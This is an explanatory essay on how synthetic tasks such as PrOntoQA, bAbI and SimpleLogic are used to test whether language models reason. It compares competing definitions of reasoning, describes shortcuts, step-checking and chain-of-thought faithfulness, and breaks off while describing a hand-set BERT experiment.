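# What counts as reasoning when language models are tested on synthetic tasks

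## Synthetic reasoning tasks and why researchers use them

A synthetic reasoning task is a set of problems, called instances, that a computer program generates from explicit rules. Researchers therefore know the right answer to each instance, the steps that lead to it and how difficult it is. They give the instances to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out whether the models reason. Typical instances are deductions about invented creatures, puzzles with strings of letters, and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another.

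Researchers disagree about what passing or failing these problems shows. They use the word "reasoning" in different senses, and some suspect that the problems are too easy to require reasoning in any sense. Both disputes depend on what a language model does between receiving a question and producing an answer.

### Forward pass, chain of thought, reasoning model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. One run of this computation is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Almost all current models are transformers, which are networks with a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called activations, at every position in the text. It does this partly through attention, an operation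 that draws on the activations at earlier positions.

A hard question gets the same number of layers as an easy one. The network processes all positions in parallel, so a single pass can do an enormous amount of arithmetic, but it limits how many operations can depend on one another in sequence. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper bounds on this number. They broke the computation into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, and looked for the longest sequence in which each operation needs the result of the one before. For Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the upper bound was 4,490 operations in the smallest model and 11,662 in the largest. Many of these operations only add up long lists of numbers, so the bounds don't represent thousands of steps of deduction. More importantly,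 the bound barely increases with the length of the text. In the largest model, doubling the length adds 20 operations.

A chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, loosens the limit. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so a result from the top layer of one pass can reach the bottom layer of the next. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much this adds for an idealised transformer. Without intermediate tokens, and assuming some standard conjectures of complexity theory, such a transformer cannot solve every case of two fairly simple problems: tracking a machine that switches between a finite number of states as it reads a string of symbols, and telling whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. It can solve the first if the number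 of intermediate tokens grows in proportion to the length of the input, and the second if the number grows with the square of that length. Logarithmic growth adds little. The proofs concern what the best possible weights could compute on inputs of any length. They do not show whether training finds those weights, and they do not rule out a real network solving short instances.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 result on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems written by people. A six-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the problems when its training included the intermediate steps, and 5.2% when researchers trained it to give the answer directly.

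Starting in 2022, researchers elicited chains of thought by putting worked examples in the prompt or telling the model to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write long chains of thought without being asked, largely through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that end in a right answer more likely. Researchers call these reasoning models. The name describes how the models were trained and doesn't establish that they reason or that the text they write reflects the computation that produced the answer.

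### A problem about a wumpus

Here is a small instance of a synthetic task:

> Every wumpus is a tumpus. Every tumpus is a rompus. Every rompus is bright. Every vumpus is dull. Max is a wumpus. Is Max bright?

The answer is yes, and it takes three steps. Max is a wumpus, so Max is a tumpus. Max is a tumpus, so Max is a rompus. Max is a rompus, so Max is bright. Each step uses a form of the logical rule modus ponens: from "every $f$ is a $g$" and "$a$ is an $f$", conclude "$a$ is a $g$". *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, which generates problems in this style to test deduction.

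The proof doesn't use the rule about the vumpus, which is there to distract. Suppose the program makes the right answer "no" in half of the instances by swapping "bright" and "dull". Without the vumpus, only one of the two words would occur in each problem, and a model could answer by checking which one, without following any rules. The vumpus rule defeats this check by making both words occur in every problem. Saparov and He found that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, answered almost perfectly when they left the distracting sentence out, and they traced this to a similar cue. A method that gives right answers without the intended steps is a shortcut. The wumpus problem still contains one, because the vumpus occurs in only one sentence and a model could ignore any creature that appears just once.

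To produce an instance, PrOntoQA first draws up a random hierarchy of creatures and properties. It picks a starting creature and walks up the hierarchy for as many steps as the experimenter has asked for. A simple grammar then turns the hierarchy into sentences, and the walk into a question, an answer and a model proof. Making the problem harder is a matter of changing a few settings. This version has five steps:

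> Every jompus is bright. Every zumpus is a vumpus. Every yumpus is a jompus. Every tumpus is a numpus. Every vumpus is dull. Every rompus is a yumpus. Every tumpus is a rompus. Every wumpus is a tumpus. Max is a wumpus. Is Max bright?

The useful rules now appear in the reverse of the order the proof needs. The vumpus appears twice, which removes the shortcut, and the path branches at the tumpus, with one branch leading to the numpus, a dead end. If each rule is drawn as an arrow, the question is whether the arrows lead from "wumpus" to "bright". This is Merrill and Sabharwal's one-way-street problem, so their theory predicts that a model that answers immediately will have trouble, but only when the diagram is large enough. The theory doesn't specify the number of steps at which the trouble should begin.

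### What generated problems offer, and what they cost

Researchers generate problems partly to avoid contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies in a model's training data. Developers train language models on a large part of the public web, including old examinations and their solutions, so a model may answer a published problem correctly from memory. A program can produce new problems, and invented words ensure that stored facts about the world don't help. The invented words matter in practice, since InstructGPT did much better in Saparov and He's tests when the problems used real animals and true rules. This protection is incomplete because Saparov and He published their generator and suggested using it to train reasoning systems. A model trained that way would be very familiar with this kind of problem, even if the instances were new.

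Researchers can also control the difficulty of generated tasks. Saparov and He could compare proofs of one, three and five steps while keeping the vocabulary and sentence style the same. This is hardly possible with problems written by people, because harder ones also tend to be longer, use rarer words and need more background knowledge, any of which could lower accuracy.

A third reason researchers use synthetic tasks is that a program can check the steps. PrOntoQA's sentences are simple enough for a program to convert each line of a model's chain of thought back into a logical formula and test whether it follows from the rules and the earlier lines. If a model writes "Max is a vumpus" and that doesn't follow, the program marks the line as invalid even when the final answer is right. Checking the steps in an essay or a medical diagnosis would require an expert, and two experts might disagree.

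The drawback of synthetic tasks is their distance from the problems people care about. The proofs in Saparov and He's experiments use only modus ponens, over at most five steps, whereas a mathematician must choose among many more possible moves at each point, and that choice is much of the work. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) acknowledged this in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, which introduced a set of generated stories called bAbI. They described their tasks as a complement to real data, not a substitute for it, and wanted any method that did well on them to be shown to work on real text too.

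### The main families

bAbI belongs to the family of short stories with questions. Its program simulates a small world in the manner of an old text adventure game, typically with four characters, six places and three objects. The characters walk about, pick things up and hand them over. The program prints what happens as sentences, from a vocabulary of about 150 words, and asks about the result: John is in the playground, John picked up the football, Bob went to the kitchen, so where is the football? There are twenty tasks. Weston and colleagues wanted each to isolate one skill, as a software test isolates one function, and the list runs from combining two facts through counting and negation to finding a path between rooms.

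In invented deduction problems, such as those about a fictional creature called a wumpus, the experimenter can choose the number of steps, the order of the sentences and the kind of world described. PrOntoQA offers three kinds of world: made-up creatures, real animals with true rules, and real animals with mostly false rules, such as "all mammals are cats". The false rules contradict what the training data contained.

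In generated arithmetic, a program fills a template with names and numbers and computes the answer from the same numbers. For example, a problem might read, "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 15 rolls. How many are left?" Researchers can vary the size of the numbers, the number of operations, and whether the text mentions irrelevant quantities. This family of tasks is the closest to schoolwork, and a template can come from a problem that a person wrote.

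Researchers also use puzzles whose size they can control. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks has $2^n - 1$ moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten disks need 1,023, while the rules stay the same. A checker can replay the moves and find the first illegal one. But such puzzles are famous, and textbooks print their solutions. Saparov and He object that a model can learn much of Blocksworld, a classic block-stacking puzzle, from its training text.

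Symbol transformation tasks remove almost all meaning. The model has to reverse a string, drop some of its letters, or find the rule that turned one row of letters into another and apply it to a third. Researchers usually adjust the difficulty by changing how many operations the model must perform in a row. In a 2021 test of Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer programs, each additional string operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, according to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*.

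### How bAbI fell

Weston and colleagues counted a bAbI task as passed at 95% accuracy, after training on 1,000 questions. An LSTM, then a standard network for text, averaged 49% over the twenty tasks. Their own best system, trained on data that marked which sentences mattered, averaged 93% but scored only 36% on path finding. They concluded that the datasets were not yet solved.

Before the year was out, Lee, He and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning in Vector Space*, had reached at least 99.5% on every task. They used an ordinary grammatical parser and a few lines of algebra. Most of the tasks, they noticed, come down to one relation, that of a thing belonging to a container. The football belongs to Mary, and Mary belongs to the garden. Give each of the three a vector of length one, write the two facts as the matrices $fm^T$ and $mg^T$, and multiply:

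$$(fm^T)(mg^T) = f(m^Tm)g^T = fg^T$$

The football is in the garden. The path-finding and relative-position tasks needed a somewhat more complex method because they involve several relations at once. Lee and colleagues warned against judging a network's capacity by bAbI alone.

Strictly speaking, this did not solve bAbI on its own terms, because people had programmed the inference and no network had learned it. The companion report, *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016), states this caveat explicitly, and Weston and colleagues had said in advance that hand-coded answers would miss the purpose. A learned solution followed a year later. In *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016) trained a network with a small bank of memory cells, between 5 and 20 in their experiments, that passed all twenty tasks with an average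 error of 0.5%. It was trained on 10,000 questions per task, ten times the original limit, so the harder version with 1,000 questions per task remained unsolved.

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained a memory network on bAbI stories after shuffling the questions, so that each story kept its right answer but was paired with an unrelated question. Accuracy was still above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks. Chance is 50% on yes-or-no questions, but the network reached 86% on the task of combining two facts and 100% on the one about characters' motives. When they kept the real questions and scrambled the stories instead, the network scored 91% on the task about the sizes of objects, against 93% with the story intact, so it was not comparing the sizes given in the story.

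All this fits the modest claim that Weston and colleagues had made. They had called the tasks prerequisites, meaning that a system that fails one will probably fail at real problems of the same kind, but a system that passes them all may still be far from full reasoning. The shuffled questions weaken even that claim, because a task that a model can pass without reading the question is a poor test of the skill in its title. Critics have said ever since that synthetic tasks are too easy, and later generators included distracting rules partly in response.

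### New theorems and old puzzles

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay published two months later, contrasts this with several results that seem to contradict it. A team at Apple had reported in 2025 that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi as the puzzles grew larger. A group at the Santa Fe Institute had found models solving visual puzzles using surface-level shortcuts.

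Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were wrong because of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have it. He may be right, since the researchers the magazine interviewed all granted that failures of older or smaller models may not carry over to the newest ones. But he offered no rerun of the experiments and said only that one would be interesting. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who does not dispute the mathematics, suspects that the models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. A perfect score on a rerun of the Apple puzzles would not settle whether he or Bubeck is right, just as passing all twenty bAbI tasks did not settle the question in 2016, because the two men disagree about what a model must do for its answer to count as reasoned.

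## Definitions of reasoning in language model research

A program can answer every wumpus problem correctly without applying a rule, by looking up the problem's text in a table of stored answers. The three-step problem has four creatures and four rules. A generator with ten invented names can assign them to the creatures in 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways, print the rules in 24 orders, and swap "bright" and "dull". That makes 241,920 problems, few enough to store with their answers in one spreadsheet.

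In a well-known thought experiment, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a sensible reply to every possible exchange up to a certain length. Philosophers now call it Blockhead. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare it to language models as sceptics see them, as systems that only memorise and repeat patterns from their training text. They treat this sceptical view as the null hypothesis, which evidence has to overturn.

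Most people would deny that the table reasons, and they could do so on either of two grounds. First, a perfect score on the stored problems gives no reason to expect a right answer when the generator adds an eleventh name or a fourth step. Second, nothing in the machine derives the conclusion from the rules, because whoever filled in the rows did that beforehand. This would be true even if the table covered every problem anyone will ever ask. The first ground is enough for a researcher who only wants to know where a model will fail, while philosophers mostly argue about the second.

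Real models can't be tables of this sort. With twenty names, the five-step problem has about 410 trillion versions, so a model that does well on a random sample of them must be using something more compact than a list, which might be the rules or a shortcut. The table is still a useful check on a proposed definition, because it gives right answers without anything else that people mean by reasoning.

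### Logical thinking, or drawing conclusions

*Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022), an early survey of the field, defines reasoning as "thinking about something in a logical and systematic way", using evidence and past experience to reach a conclusion or a decision. The definition covers deduction, where the conclusion must be true if the premises are. It also covers induction (every winged creature so far was a bird, so this one probably is too) and abduction, which picks the best explanation (the car won't start and there is a puddle under the engine, so the radiator probably leaks). The wumpus problem tests only deduction.

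It is less clear what the definition excludes. An intuitive judgement is not obviously systematic, so it might not count as reasoning. But Huang and Chang also recognise informal reasoning, which relies on intuition, experience and common sense, and they say that papers on language models usually mean this kind. They concede that the field has no clear definition, and a footnote adds that their use of the word "reasoning" doesn't imply that language models truly reason.

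The lookup table's answers are as logical and systematic as answers can be, so the definition excludes the table only if it isn't "thinking". But the definition doesn't provide a way to tell whether something thinks.

Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define reasoning without reference to thinking, as the process of drawing conclusions from available information, usually a set of premises. The conclusion does not have to follow from the premises, so the definition includes bad reasoning, which Huang and Chang's wording seems to exclude. Read loosely, it also includes the lookup table. Swapping two words in the rules reverses the table's answer, so in some sense its answers depend on the premises.

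Mondorf and Plank handle such cases by distinguishing reasoning performance from reasoning behaviour. Performance is the outcome, which researchers usually measure as accuracy. Behaviour is how the system reaches that outcome, and they define it to include "underlying mechanisms" as well as anything the system writes. This is broader than the everyday sense of "behaviour", which covers only what an observer can see. They compare studying reasoning behaviour to the think-aloud method in psychology, in which people describe their thoughts as they work on a problem. The lookup table performs perfectly, but its mechanism only searches for a matching row and draws no conclusions. The definition therefore gives the expected result that the table does not reason, but only a researcher who can inspect the mechanism can establish this.

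A review of studies that measured more than accuracy concluded that models tended to rely on surface patterns in their training data. The studies tested GPT-4 and its contemporaries or older models, so this finding is more dated than the distinction between a model's accuracy and how it reasons.

### Reasoning as a search

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define reasoning more narrowly. They first set aside two other ways of getting a right answer, memorization and comprehension. Memorization is the near-exact reproduction of text the model has seen. Their example is a multiple-choice question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Answering it depends on having seen the term "appeal to ignorance". They use "comprehension" to mean association between words that survives a paraphrase. For example, a model asked where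 Sammy might go to be where the people are can choose "populated areas" because "people" and "populated" go together.

What remains is reasoning, which they describe as a search for a connection between the concepts in the input and those in the output, by way of intermediate concepts. They take the idea from John Locke, who wrote that when the mind cannot compare two ideas directly it has to look for others to put between them. In symbols, the system starts from the input $x$ and passes through a series of states,

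$$s_1 = f_1(x), \quad s_2 = f_2(s_1), \quad \ldots, \quad s_k = f_k(s_{k-1}),$$

and it stops at the first state that satisfies a test, $H(x, s_k) = 1$. Two conditions make this a search. The choice of each step $f_t$ has to depend on the state before it, and the number of steps $k$ has to depend on the input.

In the wumpus problem, $x$ is the text and the first state is "Max is a tumpus". The next step is whichever rule applies to a tumpus, and the test is whether the state gives Max a colour. The short problem stops at $k = 3$. The longer one stops at $k = 5$ and requires a choice between two rules that apply to a tumpus.

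The definition excludes any procedure with a fixed number of steps, however intricate. If every problem in a test has exactly three steps, a model can pass by running a fixed three-step routine, which is not reasoning by this definition. Experimenters therefore have to vary the number of steps. The definition also seems to exclude the simplest deductions, such as concluding that the streets are wet because it rained and rain makes streets wet, since they use no intermediate concept.

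This definition also makes reasoning depend on what the model has seen before. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school-level word problems and another that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second can complete a familiar pattern, which they compare to muscle memory. So whether a question requires reasoning depends on the model answering it. Yet they sort their own examples by reading them, without running a model. This is risky because a model may not solve a task the way a reader expects. Kaushik and Lipton's networks passed bAbI tasks even with the questions shuffled.

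Some researchers hold that real reasoning needs a world model, an internal simulation of how things behave. Nwadike and colleagues reply that this confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs, since logic and mathematics work from explicit rules. The wumpus problem supports their argument, because its rules state everything there is to know about a wumpus.

They accept that a network could in principle carry out a search internally, but argue that a single forward pass is badly suited to it. They want researchers to test models by examining their written steps. Each step should be valid, as in Saparov and He's line-by-line checks, and the steps together should be faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model relied on. Their simplest check for faithfulness is to change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes.

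This scheme classes the spreadsheet of answers as plain memorization, but it would class a bigger table as both memorizing and reasoning. Suppose each row holds a problem and a partial proof, and the entry is the next line. Given the problem alone, the table prints "Max is a tumpus". Given the problem and that line, it prints "Max is a rompus", and so on until it reaches a colour. Longer chains take more look-ups, each look-up depends on the last line, and every line is valid. If an experimenter changes "Max is a rompus" to "Max is a vumpus", the table finds the row for the altered text and continues with "Max is dull". The table therefore satisfies the formula for search and passes the check for faithfulness, although each look-up is exact retrieval.

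### Statistical inference and approximate retrieval

Bertram Højer of the IT University of Copenhagen thinks researchers should stop using the word "reasoning". In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) observes that the usual definitions require reasoning to be logical and systematic, and argues that nothing in a language model makes it either. A model with a limited context is formally a Markov process because the probabilities for the next token depend only on the text currently in the context. The function that maps each context to these probabilities is a Markov kernel, and training adjusts it to match the statistics of a body of text. Training does not enforce any rule of logic. If a model's outputs follow modus ponens, they do so because the training text mostly did, but the match is approximate and not guaranteed.

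He proposes "inference" as a replacement, in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample. He also says that since the arrival of chain-of-thought prompting, researchers have applied "reasoning" to output laid out in steps, regardless of whether a logical process produced it.

The historical point is a good one, but the argument from Markov processes is weaker because it applies to too many systems. The lookup table is a Markov kernel written out in full. A conventional theorem prover that accepts problems up to a certain length and prints proofs is also a Markov kernel, yet it applies rules of logic by design. Showing that another machine fits this description therefore can't settle whether it reasons.

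Although developers train models to predict text and not on logical validity as such, a trained network may still contain a logical procedure, because applying the rules might be the most efficient way to predict a text full of deductions. Højer says that nobody knows whether language models can enforce logical structure, and he plans to train small ones on synthetic data with a known structure to find out. Requiring a guarantee would also rule out people. Mondorf and Plank's survey covers studies in which models and human subjects committed similar fallacies in syllogisms, and in which the subject matter of an argument influenced both.

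Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which contains a vast number of worked solutions. On his account, the model assembles something that resembles those solutions, and the chain of thought adds text to the context that makes a good answer more likely to come next. He compares this to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. He bases the comparison partly on experiments in which the intermediate text was meaningless or wrong.

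Kambhampati offers approximate retrieval as a working hypothesis about the mechanism and only implies a definition of reasoning. He thinks that models mostly don't learn the algorithm for a task, so reasoning would presumably mean running the algorithm. A lookup table is then the extreme case, where retrieval is exact. But a process that retrieves a pattern, fits it to new names, joins it to another pattern and gets the right answer on instances unlike anything in the training text would be hard to distinguish from applying rules. The hypothesis can't be tested without some limit on how approximate the retrieval can be.

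### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Højer likes the word "inference" because, for a statistician, it has no psychological connotations. But philosophers use the word for a psychological process, and some set stricter requirements for it than anyone cited so far sets for reasoning. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Paul Boghossian (2019) defends what he calls the taking condition, that inferring $q$ from $p$ requires "the thinker taking $p$ to support $q$ and drawing $q$ because of that fact".

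Boghossian argues that a person who infers $q$ from $p$ must take $p$ to support $q$. Everyone agrees that accepting $p$ must cause the person to accept $q$, but one thought can also cause another by mere association. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith has suggested adding that the transition must depend on the content of the thoughts. Boghossian answers with a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think how much suffering there is in the world. The second thought depends on the content of the first, but he hasn't inferred it. Boghossian's explanation is that the depressive doesn't take the first thought to support the second. Requiring that the first really support the second would wrongly exclude bad reasoning, since people often reason from premises that don't support their conclusions.

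A second argument concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, which follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic by a very long proof. Nobody could infer the theorem from the axioms in one step, even recklessly. The taking condition explains this, because nobody can see the axioms as supporting the theorem without the proof. Boghossian adds that a creature could be imagined that is hard-wired to go straight from the axioms to the theorem, but it would not be inferring. The lookup table is also hard-wired to go straight from input to output, so it is not inferring either.

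McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, object that the condition over-intellectualizes inference. Someone who has narrowed the search for their keys to two places, rules out one and concludes that the keys are in the other has surely made an inference. If taking is a belief, that person must also believe that the premises support the conclusion, which requires a concept of support. Small children and animals seem to reason without one. The condition may also lead to a regress. The belief that the premises support the conclusion ought to be rational, and it seems to be something one would infer from a general principle. Under the condition, that inference would require another taking belief.

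Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, replies that taking can be tacit. For example, someone who has learned the steps for unlocking a phone keeps following them while thinking about something else, and children use "so" correctly from an early age. He stops the regress by holding that the most basic takings come from intuition rather than inference. Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's earlier work, had recommended dropping the taking condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge people ordinarily think they have gained by inference.

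Boghossian rules out "machine inferences" in one sentence of the 2018 paper. He argues that the inference that matters to a theory of knowledge is something we can hold the thinker responsible for, and that we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning, only perhaps their designers, builders or users. He wrote this before ChatGPT existed, but his argument doesn't depend on what machines can do, so no score on a synthetic task or discovery about the inside of a network could count against it. He doesn't object to other people using the word more broadly, provided they remember the difference.

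Other philosophers have set conditions that researchers could investigate in a machine. *Inferential transitions* proposes that a transition between language-like mental representations counts as inference when a rule built into the system's architecture guides it, and that such guidance already amounts to implicit taking. Whether a trained network contains such representations and such a rule is partly an empirical question. If taking has to be a belief, the first question is whether language models have beliefs. To address it, Goldstein and Levinstein ask in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* what internal representations the models have and whether they have dispositions to act.

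McHugh and Way point out that one can treat $p$ as supporting $q$ without representing it as doing so, a distinction that may be more useful to experimenters than the condition itself. A model treats the rule "every rompus is bright" as support if it draws on the rule only after establishing that Max is a rompus. If it instead answers "yes" because "bright" occurs more often than "dull", it is like the depressive, since its answer depends on the text's content through an association.

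### Operational definitions

Nobody can observe taking directly, and "thinking in a logical way" is not much easier to observe, so experimenters choose an observable result and count it as reasoning. The table lists the seven operational definitions in common use and the result each would require on the three-step wumpus problem. The last column shows what a lookup table would have to store to pass.

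| What counts as reasoning | Required result on the wumpus problem | What a lookup table would have to store |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | The model answers "yes" | The answer to each problem |
| Valid steps | It writes that Max is a tumpus, then a rompus, then bright | A proof for each problem |
| Stability under rewording | It still answers "yes" with new names or reordered rules | Every rewording |
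| Success on harder instances | It still answers correctly when the chain has ten rules | The longer problems as well |
| Adaptive search | It takes more steps on a longer chain and stops at the colour | The next line for every partial proof |
| An internal algorithm | Its activations represent "tumpus", then "rompus", and altering one changes the answer as predicted | Nothing it could store would do |
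| Written steps that cause the answer | Changing "rompus" to "vumpus" in its written steps turns the answer to "no" | The next line for every partial proof |

These definitions can't be ranked from lenient to strict, because a model can meet one and fail another. A model that answers without writing any steps can't meet a definition that requires valid steps, but it might meet one that requires running an algorithm internally. Another model might write a flawless proof that had no influence on its answer. Two papers that use different definitions can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either being wrong.

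The stated definitions correspond to different rows. Nwadike and colleagues want evidence that a model's steps are valid, that its search is adaptive and that its written steps cause the answer. Højer's complaint that models lack logical consistency is about stability under rewording, and he proposes a measure of it. Kambhampati's doubts are about the internal algorithm, as is the part of Mondorf and Plank's "behaviour" that the written text doesn't show. No row corresponds to Boghossian's demand for responsibility.

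A large enough lookup table could pass the tests in six of the seven rows. This matters less in practice, because the required tables grow so quickly. No finite table covers chains of every length, and adding a few names soon requires more entries than any training set contains. But a shortcut is compact, and a model can use one to pass several of the same tests.

### Whether the word matters

Some researchers would not try to define reasoning. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google told Quanta Magazine that the goal is for a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not this is called reasoning. This is a demanding requirement, because such a system must also succeed with new names and longer chains. His position therefore amounts to choosing certain rows of the table and ignoring the heading of the first column.

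Sébastien Bubeck told the magazine that OpenAI wants models that solve important problems, and that it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than to discount it because of how they do it. This is a fair position on the unit distance proof, since mathematicians can check a proof whatever its origin. In the same interview, however, he said that the model reasons like a human would, and he invited readers to look at its published chain of thought. The published text was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of Codex. The claim that the model reasons like a human depends on what "reasons" means, and supporting it requires evidence from the last two rows of the table.

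Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, agrees that sometimes the method doesn't matter. Her example is AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which biologists use even though nobody fully understands the statistical associations it relies on. But she also wants "the right answer for the right reason, so you can trust these things", including in fields where nobody can easily verify the result.

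The practical reason to care about a model's method is the same as in the lookup table case. When a user can check each answer, the method is of scientific interest only. When the user can't, they have to rely on the model's record on earlier cases and hope the new case is similar enough. A record of right answers is little help in judging how similar it must be. A model that solves wumpus problems by applying the rules should be unaffected by an eleventh name, but one that matches rows will fail. Bubeck could reply that wide testing will find most such failures, but it will find only those that someone thought to test for.

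Mitchell also pointed the magazine to "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", a 1976 essay in which the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that programmers gave to parts of their programs. A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to show, and is likely to mislead other people and most of all himself. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anybody that it implemented some part of understanding.

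"Reasoning model", "chain of thought" and "thinking tokens" are names of the type he had in mind. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) similarly warns that "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see the systems as more human than they are. The Quanta essay accepts "reasoning" as a term like "horsepower", which no one now takes literally. The comparison is too favorable to "reasoning", because engineers agree on how to measure horsepower and researchers have no such agreement about reasoning.

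McDermott's remedy applies to the deflationary names as well. "Approximate retrieval" and "mumbling" suggest a mechanism just as "reasoning" does, so researchers need the same kind of evidence to use them. Nwadike and colleagues use "comprehension" for associations between words, which is an odd name for them. Højer chose "inference" as a neutral term, but Boghossian would consider it the most loaded word of all. Millière (2026) traces disputes like these to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which a change of vocabulary won't remove. But renaming does make a claim easier to examine. "The reasoning model solved 95% of the five-step problems" sounds like a finding about reasoning, but if it is rewritten as "G0034 printed the right word for 95% of the five-step problems", the reader has to ask which of the other six results the experimenters looked for.

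## Correct answers, valid steps and shortcuts

The simplest way to get from a test score to a conclusion about reasoning is a short argument:

1. The only way to solve the task is to make several inferences in a row.
2. The model solves the task.
3. Therefore the model makes several inferences in a row.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who doubts it has to doubt one of them. Researchers can check whether the model solves the task by counting right answers, although a high score on a sample doesn't quite prove that it does. Showing that inference is the only way to solve the task is much harder. A task's designer can write out one series of steps that leads to the answer, but would also have to rule out every other method, including those nobody has thought of. Kaushik and Lipton's network found another method for several bAbI tasks, since it did well on them even when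 given the wrong questions.

### Checking each written step

Researchers can strengthen the argument by checking the steps the model writes before its answer. Saparov and He did this for PrOntoQA using their program, which turns each line of a chain of thought into a formula. "Every tumpus is a rompus" becomes $\forall x\,(\text{tumpus}(x) \to \text{rompus}(x))$, and "Max is a tumpus" becomes $\text{tumpus}(\text{max})$.

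A line is strictly valid if it follows from the problem's rules and the earlier lines by modus ponens alone. It is broadly valid if deriving it requires another rule of logic. For example, "every wumpus is a rompus" combines two of the problem's rules without mentioning Max. A line that follows in neither way is invalid. The program also records whether a line skips a step, as when a model goes straight from "Max is a wumpus" to "Max is a rompus".

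Finally, the program checks whether the line leads towards the answer. Saparov and He call a valid step "misleading" if it doesn't. An example is "Max is a numpus", a dead end in the five-step wumpus problem.

They tested InstructGPT and several versions of GPT-3 in September 2022, with eight worked examples in each prompt and 400 problems in each condition. On five-step problems about invented creatures, 93.2% of InstructGPT's steps were strictly valid and 5.9% were invalid. But its accuracy on these problems fell to chance when the rules were listed in the reverse of the order the proof needs. In the failed proofs, InstructGPT's first departure from the reference proof was usually a misleading step, one that the rules allowed but that led away from the conclusion. The longer it stayed off the reference proof, the less likely it was to return to it. Smaller models more often went wrong by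 writing a line that didn't follow or by skipping a step.

InstructGPT was good at producing valid steps but bad at searching, so how well it reasoned depends on whether the definition of reasoning requires a successful search or only valid steps.

Saparov and He also asked whether a right answer is a sign of a right proof. Across their 48 experiments, the share of right answers matched the share of correct proofs poorly when they allowed only the exact steps of the reference proof. The match was best when they also allowed skipped steps and broadly valid ones. They concluded that this lenient standard is the best measure of a model's reasoning, and that the share of right answers is a good measure too. This is circular, because they justified each measure by its agreement with the other. The two shares could also rise and fall together across experiments even if many right answers came with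 bad proofs. Reading a valid proof also doesn't show whether it influenced the answer.

Newer models still have trouble with similar deductions when they answer at once. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, sets of rules about made-up words and asked whether a goal follows from them. According to the settings listed in the paper, the models wrote no steps before answering. With four rules, GPT-4.1 was right about 94% of the time. With 32 rules, all eight models scored within four points of the 50% expected from guessing. Larger problems had longer proofs and more irrelevant rules, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two made them harder. Writing steps first would probably raise these scores a good deal, as it did for GPT-5.4 on a simpler task in the same paper.

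### How the answer leaks into the problem

Saparov and He added distracting rules to PrOntoQA to remove shortcuts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that nobody can remove every shortcut, because some come from logic itself rather than from a poorly designed data generator.

Their task, SimpleLogic, uses very plain language. Each problem contains some facts (Alice is happy), some rules (if happy and calm, then kind) and a query (is Alice kind?). The right answer is "true" if the query follows from the facts and rules, and "false" if it doesn't. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their meanings don't affect the answer. A problem has 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, and takes up to six steps to solve.

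Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, an older transformer that classifies text but doesn't generate it. To show that BERT can do the task, they first set its weights by hand. In this version, the first of the 12 layers sorts the text into facts and rules, and later layers each apply the rules once and add whatever follows to the proven facts. It solved every problem of up to ten steps, so if a trained BERT fails on six-step problems, too few layers can't be the cause.

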